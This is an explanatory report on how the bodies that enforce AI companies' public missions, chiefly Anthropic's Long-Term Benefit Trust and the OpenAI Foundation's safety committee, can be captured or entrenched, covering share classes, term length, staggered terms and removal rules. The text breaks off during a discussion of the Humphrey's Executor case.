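# Safeguards for the independence of those who enforce an AI company's mission

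## Who enforces an AI company's mission, and what it means to capture them

A mission enforcer is a person or body with formal power to hold an AI company to its stated public purpose. The best-known examples are at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees elect most of the company's directors. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, and a committee of its board can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the Foundation because it is a charity.

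Anthropic explained in 2023 why it created its trust. In an ordinary corporation, only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have strong reasons to look after stockholders and weaker reasons to look after anyone else. This matters most when a company's decisions have large externalities, which are costs or benefits to people who never agreed to the transaction. Anthropic expected the externalities of AI to be unusually large, and it wanted a majority of its directors to answer both to stockholders and to a body with no money at stake.

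An AI company may choose the members of the body that enforces its mission, pay them, supply nearly everything they know about the technology, and employ the people they talk to every week. Over time they may come to serve the company instead of the mission, which scholars of regulation call capture. The usual remedy is insulation, meaning any rule that makes enforcers harder to reward, punish, deprive of resources or replace. The drawback is that nobody can correct a body whose members can't be replaced.

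### Some legal vocabulary

A corporation's stockholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints and oversees the chief executive. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. The two main ones are the duty of loyalty, which forbids directors from putting private interests first, and the duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and pay attention before deciding.

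A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those its conduct affects, and a public benefit written into its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for "the long-term benefit of humanity". Shortly before trading began, The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported that Anthropic was about to become the most valuable PBC. The PBC form obliges directors to weigh the public's interests, but it gives the public no vote and no way to remove a director who weighs them badly. Anthropic said it added a trust for this reason.

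Companies can also issue more than one class of share. One class might carry the right to elect certain directors but no claim on profits, or the reverse, which separates control of the company from its profits.

Trustees normally manage a trust's property for beneficiaries, who can sue a careless or dishonest trustee. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes Anthropic's trust as a purpose trust, which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. Its purpose is the same as the company's. Although the arrangement may be meant to benefit humanity, no ordinary person is a beneficiary with an obvious right to sue.

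Charities pose a similar problem because they have no stockholders, and their beneficiaries may be too many and too scattered to defend themselves. The law therefore gives the job of defending them to a state's attorney general. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets in the state, including the assets of nonprofits chartered in other states.

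### Anthropic after its stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company has five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October, gives these rights to each class:

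| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Investors, including the public | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the "Class T directors", a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company that the co-founders own | 50.1% of all votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
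| E | Employees other than co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

On listing day, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, put the trust's share of the board at four of seven directors. The founders control the choice of the other three because their single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote, more than all other stockholders combined. They vote it through a limited liability company whose initial members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; and five other co-founders. People who buy Anthropic stock on the open market can therefore vote, but they cannot decide who sits on the board as long as the founders' company votes its share.

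In 2023 the trust could elect one of five directors, and it would gain more seats as time passed or the company raised more money. By early October 2026 it had the right to fill four of seven seats but had filled only three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, names the three directors as Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. While the fourth seat was empty, the board had three trust-elected directors and three others, so the trust lacked a majority, and the chief executive broke ties under the certificate of incorporation then in force.

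The trust has places for five trustees. As of 21 October 2026 it had four, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist

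The fifth seat had been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become an Anthropic executive. Shah is the only one of the five original trustees from 2023 who remains.

The trust's powers have important limits. It has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, and it takes no share of profits. Its stock entitles it to advance notice of certain major board actions, but not to veto them. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Even on the release of a dangerous model, the trustees have only indirect influence, because they choose directors, who in turn oversee the chief executive. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board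 on such questions.

The trust's control of its own seats is also limited, because the registration statement gives it authority to elect and remove its directors "generally", which leaves room for exceptions. Mowshowitz (2026) read the full document and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

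### OpenAI after its restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Its leaders later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, the company settled in October 2025 on a structure that keeps the nonprofit in control of the business. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC.

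OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the Foundation's stake at closing as 26% of the equity, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the rest. A 26% stake would not ordinarily control anything. The Foundation's control comes from a special share class that it alone holds, Class N. (At Anthropic, confusingly, Class N is the stock *without* votes.)

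The conditions on which the two attorneys general did not oppose the deal are the restructuring agreements: a memorandum with California and a statement from Delaware. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these main powers:

- The Foundation's board alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
- The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its material assets, amend its governance guidelines, or weaken the Class N rights. With limited exceptions it also needs approval to create other shares that vote on directors.
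- On safety and security issues the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require measures up to halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.

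A court in San Francisco hears disputes under the memorandum, which neither side can end alone. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, pointed out in its November 2025 analysis that the Foundation has the exclusive right to appoint directors but not the exclusive right to remove them.

The SSC is closer than Anthropic's trust to the decisions that worry people. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the committee can block the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, while most of his fellow directors also sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and to the committee. At the company he is only a non-voting observer. Outsiders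 cannot tell which decisions need the committee's approval because OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", an omission that Not For Private Gain (2026) criticized in September.

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. The power over charitable assets that brought two attorneys general into OpenAI's affairs has no obvious counterpart there.

### What counts as capture

An enforcer is captured when it regularly serves the interests of those it is meant to check. A single bad decision does not amount to capture, and neither does a decision that pleases the company, because the company's mission and its business interests can coincide most of the time.

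The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss use a stricter definition for government agencies. For Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, capture consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They insist on intent because a rule can suit an industry through drift, coincidence or error, or as a by-product of serving the public well. Anyone who alleges capture should, on their account, do three things:

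1. Offer a model of the public interest that argument or evidence could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

They accept that so high a bar will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are much more common.

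An AI company's written mission can stand in for the public interest, but this is only a limited help because a phrase like "the long-term benefit of humanity" can support both releasing a model and withholding it. Requiring that capture be intentional is right when accusing a particular trustee or committee, but too strict when designing the institution. A designer wants to remove the opportunity for capture before anyone tries to use it, and should also care about an enforcer that gradually adopts the company's way of thinking without anyone having planned it.

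Capture is hard to distinguish from other causes of weak regulation. In *Agency Hygiene*, the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley (2010) discusses a natural-gas pipeline explosion that killed seven people in California in September 2010. Government reports had raised doubts for a decade about the federal agency responsible for pipeline safety. The industry might have captured the agency, but the agency might also have lacked legal authority or money, or its staff might have been incompetent. It might even have been doing its job properly, if preventing every explosion would cost more than the public would bear. The test for capture is whether the agency would have done its duty more zealously without undue pressure from the companies it regulated. Records of meetings and phone calls between the agency and the industry would not settle that, and neither would a list of lenient decisions.

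Suppose OpenAI's SSC approves a model that goes on to do serious damage. Its members may have studied the evidence and honestly agreed with the company. They may have had too little staff, time or information to find the flaw. They may have judged the evidence poorly. Or they may have been unwilling to cross people they depended on. Only the last is capture, and only capture calls for more insulation. Extra protection for incompetent members would make things worse, and a committee that is merely weak needs staff. Not For Private Gain described that kind of weakness in September 2026, when it reported that it could find no public evidence of dedicated staff for the Foundation's oversight of the company.

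However, an enforcer's weakness can result from capture. Bagley noted that an agency may lack money because the industry it regulates lobbied the legislature to cut its budget. A company that controls its enforcer's resources could get the same result without persuading anyone.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefit of regulation but leave the public better off than with none. It is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a different policy and agency. They think weak capture may be fairly common and strong capture rarer than its theorists suppose. The distinction matters for AI companies because an enforcer that does whatever the company wants can do harm simply by existing. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the first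 federal railroad commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while supervising almost entirely in name, and that it would lean further toward the railroads' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that this advice, often quoted as proof of capture, proves only what one interested lawyer predicted. It is still a good explanation of why a company might want a weak enforcer.

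### Five routes to capture

Engstrom (2013) summarises the older theory of capture, in which the side with concentrated costs or benefits organises more easily than the side whose stakes are diffuse, and tends to win. A delayed model launch may cost an AI company and its investors a great deal, and they know it at once. Nearly everyone gains a little from the delay, but most of them will never hear of it. This imbalance can influence an enforcer through appointment, the threat of removal, money, dependence for information, or a shared outlook.

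Whoever appoints the enforcers can capture them by picking people who are unlikely to object, with no need to pressure them later. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now choose their successors, but Anthropic has said that they do so "in consultation with Anthropic". Frazier called the choice of five people for such a task "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees might preserve the mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

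A member who has taken office may still fear losing it. The clearest case in the industry is OpenAI's old board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The episode is good evidence that directors with full legal power to act can lose their seats for using it. It is of little use for judging safety oversight itself, because an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal.

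Financial influence can come from salaries, shares, grants, contracts with a member's other employer, or the hope of a later job. Anthropic's trustees hold no financial stake in the company, while the OpenAI Foundation holds a very large stake in OpenAI and a long-dated right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold. Most financial influence will not look like a bribe. For example, a trustee who might like to work at the company later has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if no one has mentioned a position.

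Dependence for information is harder to notice, because the enforcer may be sincere. Bagley described agencies that rely on regulated firms for data and lack the means to examine it sceptically. An AI company runs most of the tests on its unreleased models, writes the summaries, and chooses which anomalies to mention. Committee members who see only those summaries can vote in good faith and still reach the decision the company would have made for them.

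The last route to capture is a shared outlook. Engstrom describes a newer literature on "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry brings its regulators to think as it does, without needing threats or payment. AI safety is unusually exposed to this because relevant experts are few and tend to know one another. Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026, had been one of Anthropic's first five trustees. His two roles show how small the pool is, though not that he shares either company's outlook. This kind of capture is also the hardest to tell apart from honest agreement, since a captured enforcer and a persuaded one would give the same reasons.

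### Why formal independence is not enough

American lawyers usually call an agency independent when it is independent of the President. Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, argued that this is often not the kind of independence that protects the public. Discussions of independent agencies had concentrated on three features:

- The President can dismiss the agency's heads only for cause, meaning for listed reasons such as neglect or misconduct.
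- Several members lead the agency instead of one.
- The agency need not submit its rules to a White House office for cost-benefit review.

All three protections weaken a political superior's control, but none stops an industry from offering a commissioner a job, controlling the data, or asking Congress to cut the budget. The legal scholar who reviewed Barkow's article for Jotwell thinks experience supports her argument, since many agencies with these protections have still given in to industry.

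Barkow proposed looking instead at what she called equalizing factors, features of an agency's design that offset pressure when one side is rich and organised and the other is the general public. She counted five. Another review, by Gillian Metzger for Jotwell in 2011, described them in terms that come to roughly this list:

- guaranteed funding
- expertise requirements for appointees, and limits on the "revolving door" between agency and industry
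- relationships with other federal agencies
- relationships with the states
- the agency's ability to gather and publish information, testify to Congress and represent itself in court without going through anyone else

As evidence, she compared two consumer agencies. The Consumer Product Safety Commission relied on the traditional protections and had a poor reputation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had several of the equalizing factors. The comparison supports her criticism of the traditional protections better than it supports her alternative, because Congress had only just created the bureau and it had no record yet when she wrote. One ineffective commission is also not enough to show which missing feature was to blame.

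Metzger's observation that how to make an agency independent depends on what it should be independent *from* still applies to AI companies. Class T stock makes Anthropic's trust independent of investors who buy shares on the market, since they cannot outvote it on the directors it elects. But the stock doesn't affect who suggests the next trustee or who prepares the briefing for the next meeting. Similarly, OpenAI's Foundation can have the sole right to appoint the company's directors and still judge the company from the company's own perspective.

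### Entrenchment, and two questions for every safeguard

Entrenchment is a different failure from capture. An enforcer is entrenched when nobody can correct or replace it, even when it errs or abuses its power. Trustees with no financial stake in a company could still lose interest in the work, misunderstand the technology, or use their power over the board to promote a cause of their own. If every rule against outside pressure has worked as intended, nobody can stop them.

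Anthropic acknowledged the conflict when it introduced its trust. It wanted an arrangement that would resist attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, but it also called the trust an experiment that it was unlikely to get right on the first try. Its compromise in 2023 was a set of "failsafe" provisions that let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority grew as the trust gained seats. Stockholders could use these provisions to correct a trust that made bad decisions, but they could also use them to overrule one whose decisions were merely inconvenient to them.

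Any proposed safeguard should therefore be assessed for which route to capture it closes and which means of correcting a bad enforcer it removes.

Some rules, such as a ban on trustees owning the company's stock, are easy to assess. The ban makes it harder to capture trustees with money and no harder to dismiss bad ones, though it may shrink the field of candidates. Term length is harder to assess. Under the 2023 arrangement, an Anthropic trustee serves for one year, so the other trustees have an annual chance to drop a colleague, whether for being unfit for the job or for making trouble.

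## Fixed and staggered terms

A designer has to choose how long trustees' terms last, whether trustees can serve again, and whether all their terms end together. These choices have different effects, though people often combine them into one recommendation for "long, staggered terms". Length determines how long trustees can disregard the people who appointed them. Renewability determines whether those people can influence trustees by offering them another term. Staggering terms so that they end in different years limits how many seats anyone can fill at once.

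### Renewable and single terms

Whether a term can be renewed matters most, because whoever decides on renewal can use it as a reward. A committee member with a renewable ten-year term might act independently for eight years, then become cautious in the last two as renewal approaches. A member with a single three-year term has much less time in office but can't earn a second term by pleasing anybody.

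From 1998, judges on the European Court of Human Rights served six-year terms and could stand again. Each government proposes three candidates for its country's seat, and a parliamentary assembly elects one. A country's judge also sits on the panels that decide the more important cases against that country, so judges who wanted a second term needed a nomination from a government whose conduct they had judged. In June 2010 a reform replaced the renewable terms with single nine-year terms, and its drafters said they wanted to strengthen the judges' independence and impartiality.

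Central banks face a similar problem, because governments would often like lower interest rates before an election. The six members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve single eight-year terms. The US Federal Reserve's seven governors have fourteen-year terms and cannot be reappointed after serving a full one. But someone who fills the rest of a departed governor's term can then receive a full term, which is how Alan Greenspan stayed from 1987 to 2006. The Federal Reserve's chair also has a four-year term in that role, which the President can renew with the Senate's consent, so the most powerful governor has the most to gain from the President's approval.

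| Office | Length of term | Can a member serve again? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, European Court of Human Rights, 1998–2010 | 6 years | Yes |
| Judge, European Court of Human Rights, since June 2010 | 9 years | No |
| Executive board member, European Central Bank | 8 years | No |
| Governor, US Federal Reserve | 14 years | Not after a full term |
| Chair, US Federal Reserve | 4 years | Yes |
| Trustee, Anthropic's LTBT (2023 design) | 1 year | Yes |

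Single terms have a drawback, which the economic theory of delegation helps to explain. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) describes two standard problems with giving authority to an agent. Adverse selection means picking the wrong sort of agent, and moral hazard means that an agent, once chosen, may not make an effort, use its expertise or follow its instructions. Renewable terms reduce moral hazard because a member who wants to stay has a reason to work. A designer who rules out renewal has to rely much more on choosing well at the start. Gersen also notes that many models of bureaucracy assume officials want leisure, rather than bigger budgets or more power. If that assumption is right, the danger of a long single term is that a member does very little for many years.

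Whether renewable terms help an enforcer's independence depends on who grants the renewal. An enforcer whose renewal depends on the company has a reason to be lenient with it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the OpenAI Foundation, serve four-year terms and can seek re-election from voters, who may want them to be strict with OpenAI.

### Do people facing renewal decide differently?

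The clearest numbers come from Pennsylvania, where trial judges keep their seats by winning a yes-or-no vote every ten years. The political scientists Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon studied 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery from the 1990s, comparing them by how soon the judge faced the next vote. They expected judges to become harsher as the vote approached, because voters notice a lenient sentence more readily than an excessive one. They found that sentences did lengthen, and attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 additional years of imprisonment to the effect.

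The design is strong because it measures how judges change as a vote approaches. Simply comparing elected with appointed judges could reflect differences between the kinds of people who hold each job. But the judges were responding to the public, whereas the worry is that an AI company's enforcer will respond to the company.

State supreme courts are a closer parallel. In some states, the governor or the legislature decides whether a judge stays on. Joanna Shepherd, a legal scholar, studied state supreme court decisions from 1995 to 1998 and found that judges who depended on those branches for reappointment were more likely to side with them. Erik Voeten, a political scientist, studied dissents in the European Court of Human Rights before its reform. He found some evidence that judges with insecure careers favoured their own governments, though he was mostly positive about the court's impartiality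 overall.

These results make it likely that renewal influences some enforcers, but they don't show how much it would influence a trustee. Judging is a full-time career, and losing a judgeship can be a disaster. Two of Anthropic's four trustees run other organisations, so losing their seats would harm them less. On the other hand, a trustee with a one-year term is never more than twelve months from renewal, while Pennsylvania's judges went ten years between votes and made many of their decisions far from one.

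### The arithmetic of staggering

Suppose a body has five seats with five-year terms, and one term ends each year. If someone hostile to the mission gains the power to fill vacancies, they must wait for three vacancies to appoint a majority. That takes between two and three years, depending on how soon the first vacancy comes. With one-year terms, it would take at most a year, because every seat would fall vacant within that time.

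More generally, if there are *n* seats, where *n* is odd, with evenly staggered terms of *T* years, a seat opens every *T*/*n* years. A majority is *m* = (*n* + 1)/2 seats, so the appointer must wait between (*m* − 1)*T*/*n* and *mT*/*n* years to fill a majority, depending on when the first vacancy comes.

| Arrangement | Wait for a majority | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Five seats, one-year terms ending together | 0 to 1 year | 6 months |
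| Five seats, five-year terms ending together | 0 to 5 years | 2½ years |
| Five seats, five-year terms, one ending each year | 2 to 3 years | 2½ years |
| Seven seats, fourteen-year terms, one ending every two years (the Federal Reserve) | 6 to 8 years | 7 years |

The averages assume that the appointer is equally likely to gain power at any point in the cycle. On that assumption, the average wait is half the length of a term whether or not the terms are staggered, so slowing the takeover on average requires longer terms. Staggering makes the wait predictable, because the terms no longer all end at once. If all five terms end together, an appointer who arrives in the right month can replace everyone immediately, while one who arrives a month later must wait almost five years.

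These protections depend on members staying until their terms end. Federal Reserve governors often leave early, which gives a president more vacancies to fill than the staggered schedule alone would. Staggering also doesn't protect against a hostile appointer who can dismiss members before their terms end.

Staggered terms also delay the replacement of bad members. If a company has already captured the five members, a well-meaning appointer must wait two to three years to appoint a majority, and until then the captured members can approve whatever the company proposes. Because staggering protects any existing majority, good or bad, it makes most sense where the designer has reason to trust the first members more than whoever will choose later ones.

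Staggered terms protect less when the members choose their own successors, as the LTBT's trustees do, because no outsider ever fills a vacancy. Suppose the company has won over three of five trustees, and one term ends each year. If departing trustees can vote on their replacements, the three win every vote, so waiting for their terms to end doesn't help. If departing trustees can't vote, then when one of the three leaves, the remaining four split two against two, and the two independent trustees can block a bad successor. But once the company has won over four, at least three of them remain after any single departure, which is enough to choose the successor.

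Staggering makes the incumbents more secure in such a body. Newcomers arrive one at a time and join a majority that already has habits and a relationship with the company. If terms are renewable, newcomers also need that majority's votes to stay.

### What one-year terms have done for Anthropic's trust

LTBT trustees serve one-year terms, and their fellow trustees decide whether to renew them. The lawyers who designed the trust wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023 that the one-year term was meant to ensure that trustees' peers re-evaluated them frequently. They also wrote that trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. The company therefore cannot renew a trustee's term itself, but if "appointments" includes reappointments, it can comment on every trustee every year.

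The rest of the rules are hard to assess. In early October 2026, loops noted that the trust agreement was not public and might contain further rules on how trustees are chosen. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, also described the trust's governing provisions as undisclosed. Anthropic has not said in its public summaries whether trustees vote on their own renewal or whether their terms end together.

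The trustees' arrivals and departures are public, however. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* named the first five trustees in 2023, and nine people have served in all.

| Date | Change | Trustees in office |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny, Zach Robinson and Neil Buddy Shah begin | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 |
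| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

Five of the nine have left. Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises governments, and stepped down to avoid possible conflicts with its policy work. Christiano left for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms", and quoted both speaking warmly about the company. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) reported that Cuéllar became the company's first chief global affairs officer on 4 August.

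The main benefit of short terms so far has been easy exit. People who run large organisations can more readily commit to one year than to nine, and a trustee whose other work begins to conflict with the role can leave without much fuss. The annual re-evaluation has had less visible benefit. Nobody has publicly attributed a departure to a bad review from colleagues, though a trust could drop someone quietly by announcing that the person's term had ended. Bahl and Robinson each served for more than two years, so their colleagues must have kept them on at least twice. Shah has now served for more than three.

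The trust has also not had all five members since December 2023, and it has fallen to three members three times. The remaining trustees choose the new ones, so if a simple majority is enough, two people could choose the next trustee whenever only three are in office. The trust also left its fourth seat on the company's board empty for months after Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, as loops pointed out. Short terms require the trustees to spend more time on recruitment and renewal, but they did not necessarily cause these gaps, since Matheny, Christiano and Cuéllar left for reasons that could have ended a longer term just as easily.

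Cuéllar's departure also points to a problem that no rule on renewal can fix, which is that the company can offer its overseers jobs. He served for less than seven months and then took a job with the company he had been overseeing. When he joined the trust, he had announced plans to lead two programmes at Stanford University, so there is no reason to suppose he became a trustee in the hope of working for Anthropic. A single term removes the reward of renewal, but the company can still offer the member a job afterwards, and the shorter the term, the sooner the member has to think about their next job.

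Bernanke, who joined the trust in July, led the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 (Anthropic, 2026). The Fed gives its governors fourteen-year terms so that they can make unpopular decisions, whereas a trustee serves for one year, after which the other trustees decide whether he stays. This may do no harm if they are as independent as Bernanke is. But if the company wins over three of the five trustees, those three can remove the other two within a year by declining to renew their terms, without having to allege misconduct or give any other reason.

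A single term of several years would prevent this, but a trustee who lost interest or turned out not to understand the technology might then stay for years. The case for the one-year term was stronger in 2023, when the trust was an experiment and chose only one director. The trust now has the right to choose a majority of the board, so the company and its investors have more to gain from a compliant trust.

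### Anthropic's plan for a staggered board

Anthropic intends to stagger its directors' terms once the special Class F share, which it created for its founders as part of its stock market listing, goes away. Lichtenberg reported that this happens after the company that holds the share has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, with one group facing election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Since five founders would have to leave first, the change may be decades away.

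If the board still has seven seats, the groups will have two, two and three members. Anyone who could win every election would gain two or three seats in the first year and have four or five by the second. They would therefore need two elections, about a year apart, to gain a majority, instead of the one they would need if all the directors faced election every year.

As long as the trust elects most of the directors, no buyer of shares can take over the board this way. A staggered board becomes more important if the trust's special Class T stock disappears or passes to another holder. Anthropic has planned for both cases. KSL reported that directors would have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose even if the stock's new holder had no commitment to the mission. Staggered terms would give the sitting directors at least a year to apply those provisions, unless the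 new holder could remove them sooner.

The plan could also slow down the trust itself. If the directors the trust elects are spread across the three groups, trustees with one-year terms will elect directors for three years. A trustee could choose a director and leave the trust long before that director faced re-election.

Research on ordinary companies leaves little doubt that staggered boards obstruct takeovers. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian studied hostile bids from 1996 to 2000. They called a staggered board "effective" if a bidder could not get around it, for example by adding seats or dismissing directors early. No bidder in their data defeated an effective staggered board by winning elections. Such a board raised the average target's chance of staying independent from 34% to 61%.

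Whether stockholders benefit is much less clear. The same study found that stockholders of targets that stayed independent did worse than they would have if their companies had accepted the bids. In 2005 Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found that companies with staggered boards tended to have lower market values, but this could be because struggling companies are the ones that want protection. Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe later followed companies as they adopted or dropped staggered boards and found no evidence that staggering lowered value. At companies engaged in innovation, staggered boards were associated with higher value, perhaps because protection from a quick sale makes it easier to commit to long projects. Yakov Amihud, Markus Schmid and Steven Davidoff Solomon re-examined the conflicting results in 2018 and found no significant effect on average. Big American companies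 have largely moved to annual elections, and KSL notes that this makes them more responsive to stockholders on matters such as executive pay and strategy.

For an AI company with a public mission, the takeover findings are more useful than the findings on value. An enforcer might want the company to do something that lowers its share price, such as delaying a model, so a rise or fall in value would not prove whether staggering had protected the mission. The research establishes that staggering gives directors more time, but they could use it to defend either the mission or their own positions, depending on who they are.

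### Long terms and a fast-moving technology

An enforcer who began a five-year term in December 2021 would have taken office almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and would be finishing about now. If chosen for expertise in the AI systems of 2021, they would have had to relearn much of the subject in office. This is a reason to doubt that the nine-year term of a human rights judge, or the fourteen-year term of a central banker, would suit an AI company's enforcer.

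Rapid change also makes delays in replacing a committee more consequential. Three years is a long time to wait to repair a captured committee if the company releases several generations of models in the meantime. But if the committee is doing its job, three years of protection may cover the decisions that matter most. A designer can't know in advance which will be the case.

Frequent turnover has its own drawback, because new members know less than the executives they oversee. American state legislatures provide some evidence. Several states limited how many terms legislators could serve, and in 2002 John Carey and three other political scientists surveyed legislators in all fifty states. Those under term limits paid less attention to the demands of their own districts and more to other concerns, which is roughly the independence that a single term should produce. But power also moved from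 the legislature to governors and the bureaucracy. An enforcer with constantly changing members could likewise lose influence to the company's permanent management, which would know far more about past decisions and the reasons for them.

Members don't all need current technical expertise, because staff and outside advisers can provide it. But they need enough time to learn how the company works and to see whether its earlier assurances were true. Single, staggered terms of three or four years would give them that time and still be shorter than central bankers' terms. With five evenly staggered seats and four-year terms, an outside appointer would need about 19 to 29 months to replace a majority. The same terms at Anthropic's trust would protect trustees from their colleagues' annual vote, but because the trust has no outside appointer, nobody outside it would gain a way to replace them.

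## Protection against removal

A four-year term guarantees a trustee four years in office only if nobody can end it early. Office-holders who serve at will have the least protection, because whoever can remove them may do so at any time, for any reason or none. A for-cause rule allows dismissal only for listed reasons, which in American statutes are usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A notice-and-reasons rule allows dismissal for almost any reason, but the remover must announce it in advance and explain it.

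| | At will | Notice and reasons | For cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Whoever holds the removal power | The same, after notifying someone such as a legislature | The same, sometimes after a hearing |
| What counts as a good reason | Anything | Almost anything, if explained | Only the listed causes |
| Who can challenge it | Usually nobody | The dismissed person | The dismissed person |
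| What a court can examine | Whether the right person made the decision | Whether the notice and explanation were adequate | Whether the reason is on the list and the facts support it |
| What a court might order | Usually nothing | Proper notice, or pay for the notice period | Back pay, reinstatement, or staying in office during the lawsuit |

Under each of these rules, the person who wants the dismissal normally acts first. The dismissed official must then find a lawyer, go to court and wait for a ruling.

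### What a remedy is worth

A removal rule deters a company only if the company would lose more by breaking it than by keeping the enforcer. Having to pay back pay is rarely enough to deter it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $180 million a day. If a trustee earned $200,000 a year and had four years left to serve, full back pay would be $800,000, or about six minutes of revenue.

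Reinstatement is a useful remedy, but it can come too late. Suppose a company unlawfully dismisses a committee member who opposes the release of a model, and a court reinstates her a year later. By then the company has released the model. The most useful court order keeps her in office during the lawsuit, so that the company gains nothing by dismissing her before the court rules.

Delay also discourages people from suing. President Trump dismissed Federal Trade Commission (FTC) members Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya in March 2025, and both sued. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies* reported that Bedoya later withdrew from the case to look for other work.

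### Humphrey's Executor and its overruling

The best-known American case on for-cause removal is *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the FTC, which polices unfair competition, because the two disagreed about policy. The statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Humphrey died a few months later, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Supreme Court upheld the restriction on the President's power, so the estate could collect the salary, but Roosevelt had replaced Humphrey with his own choice long before the ruling.

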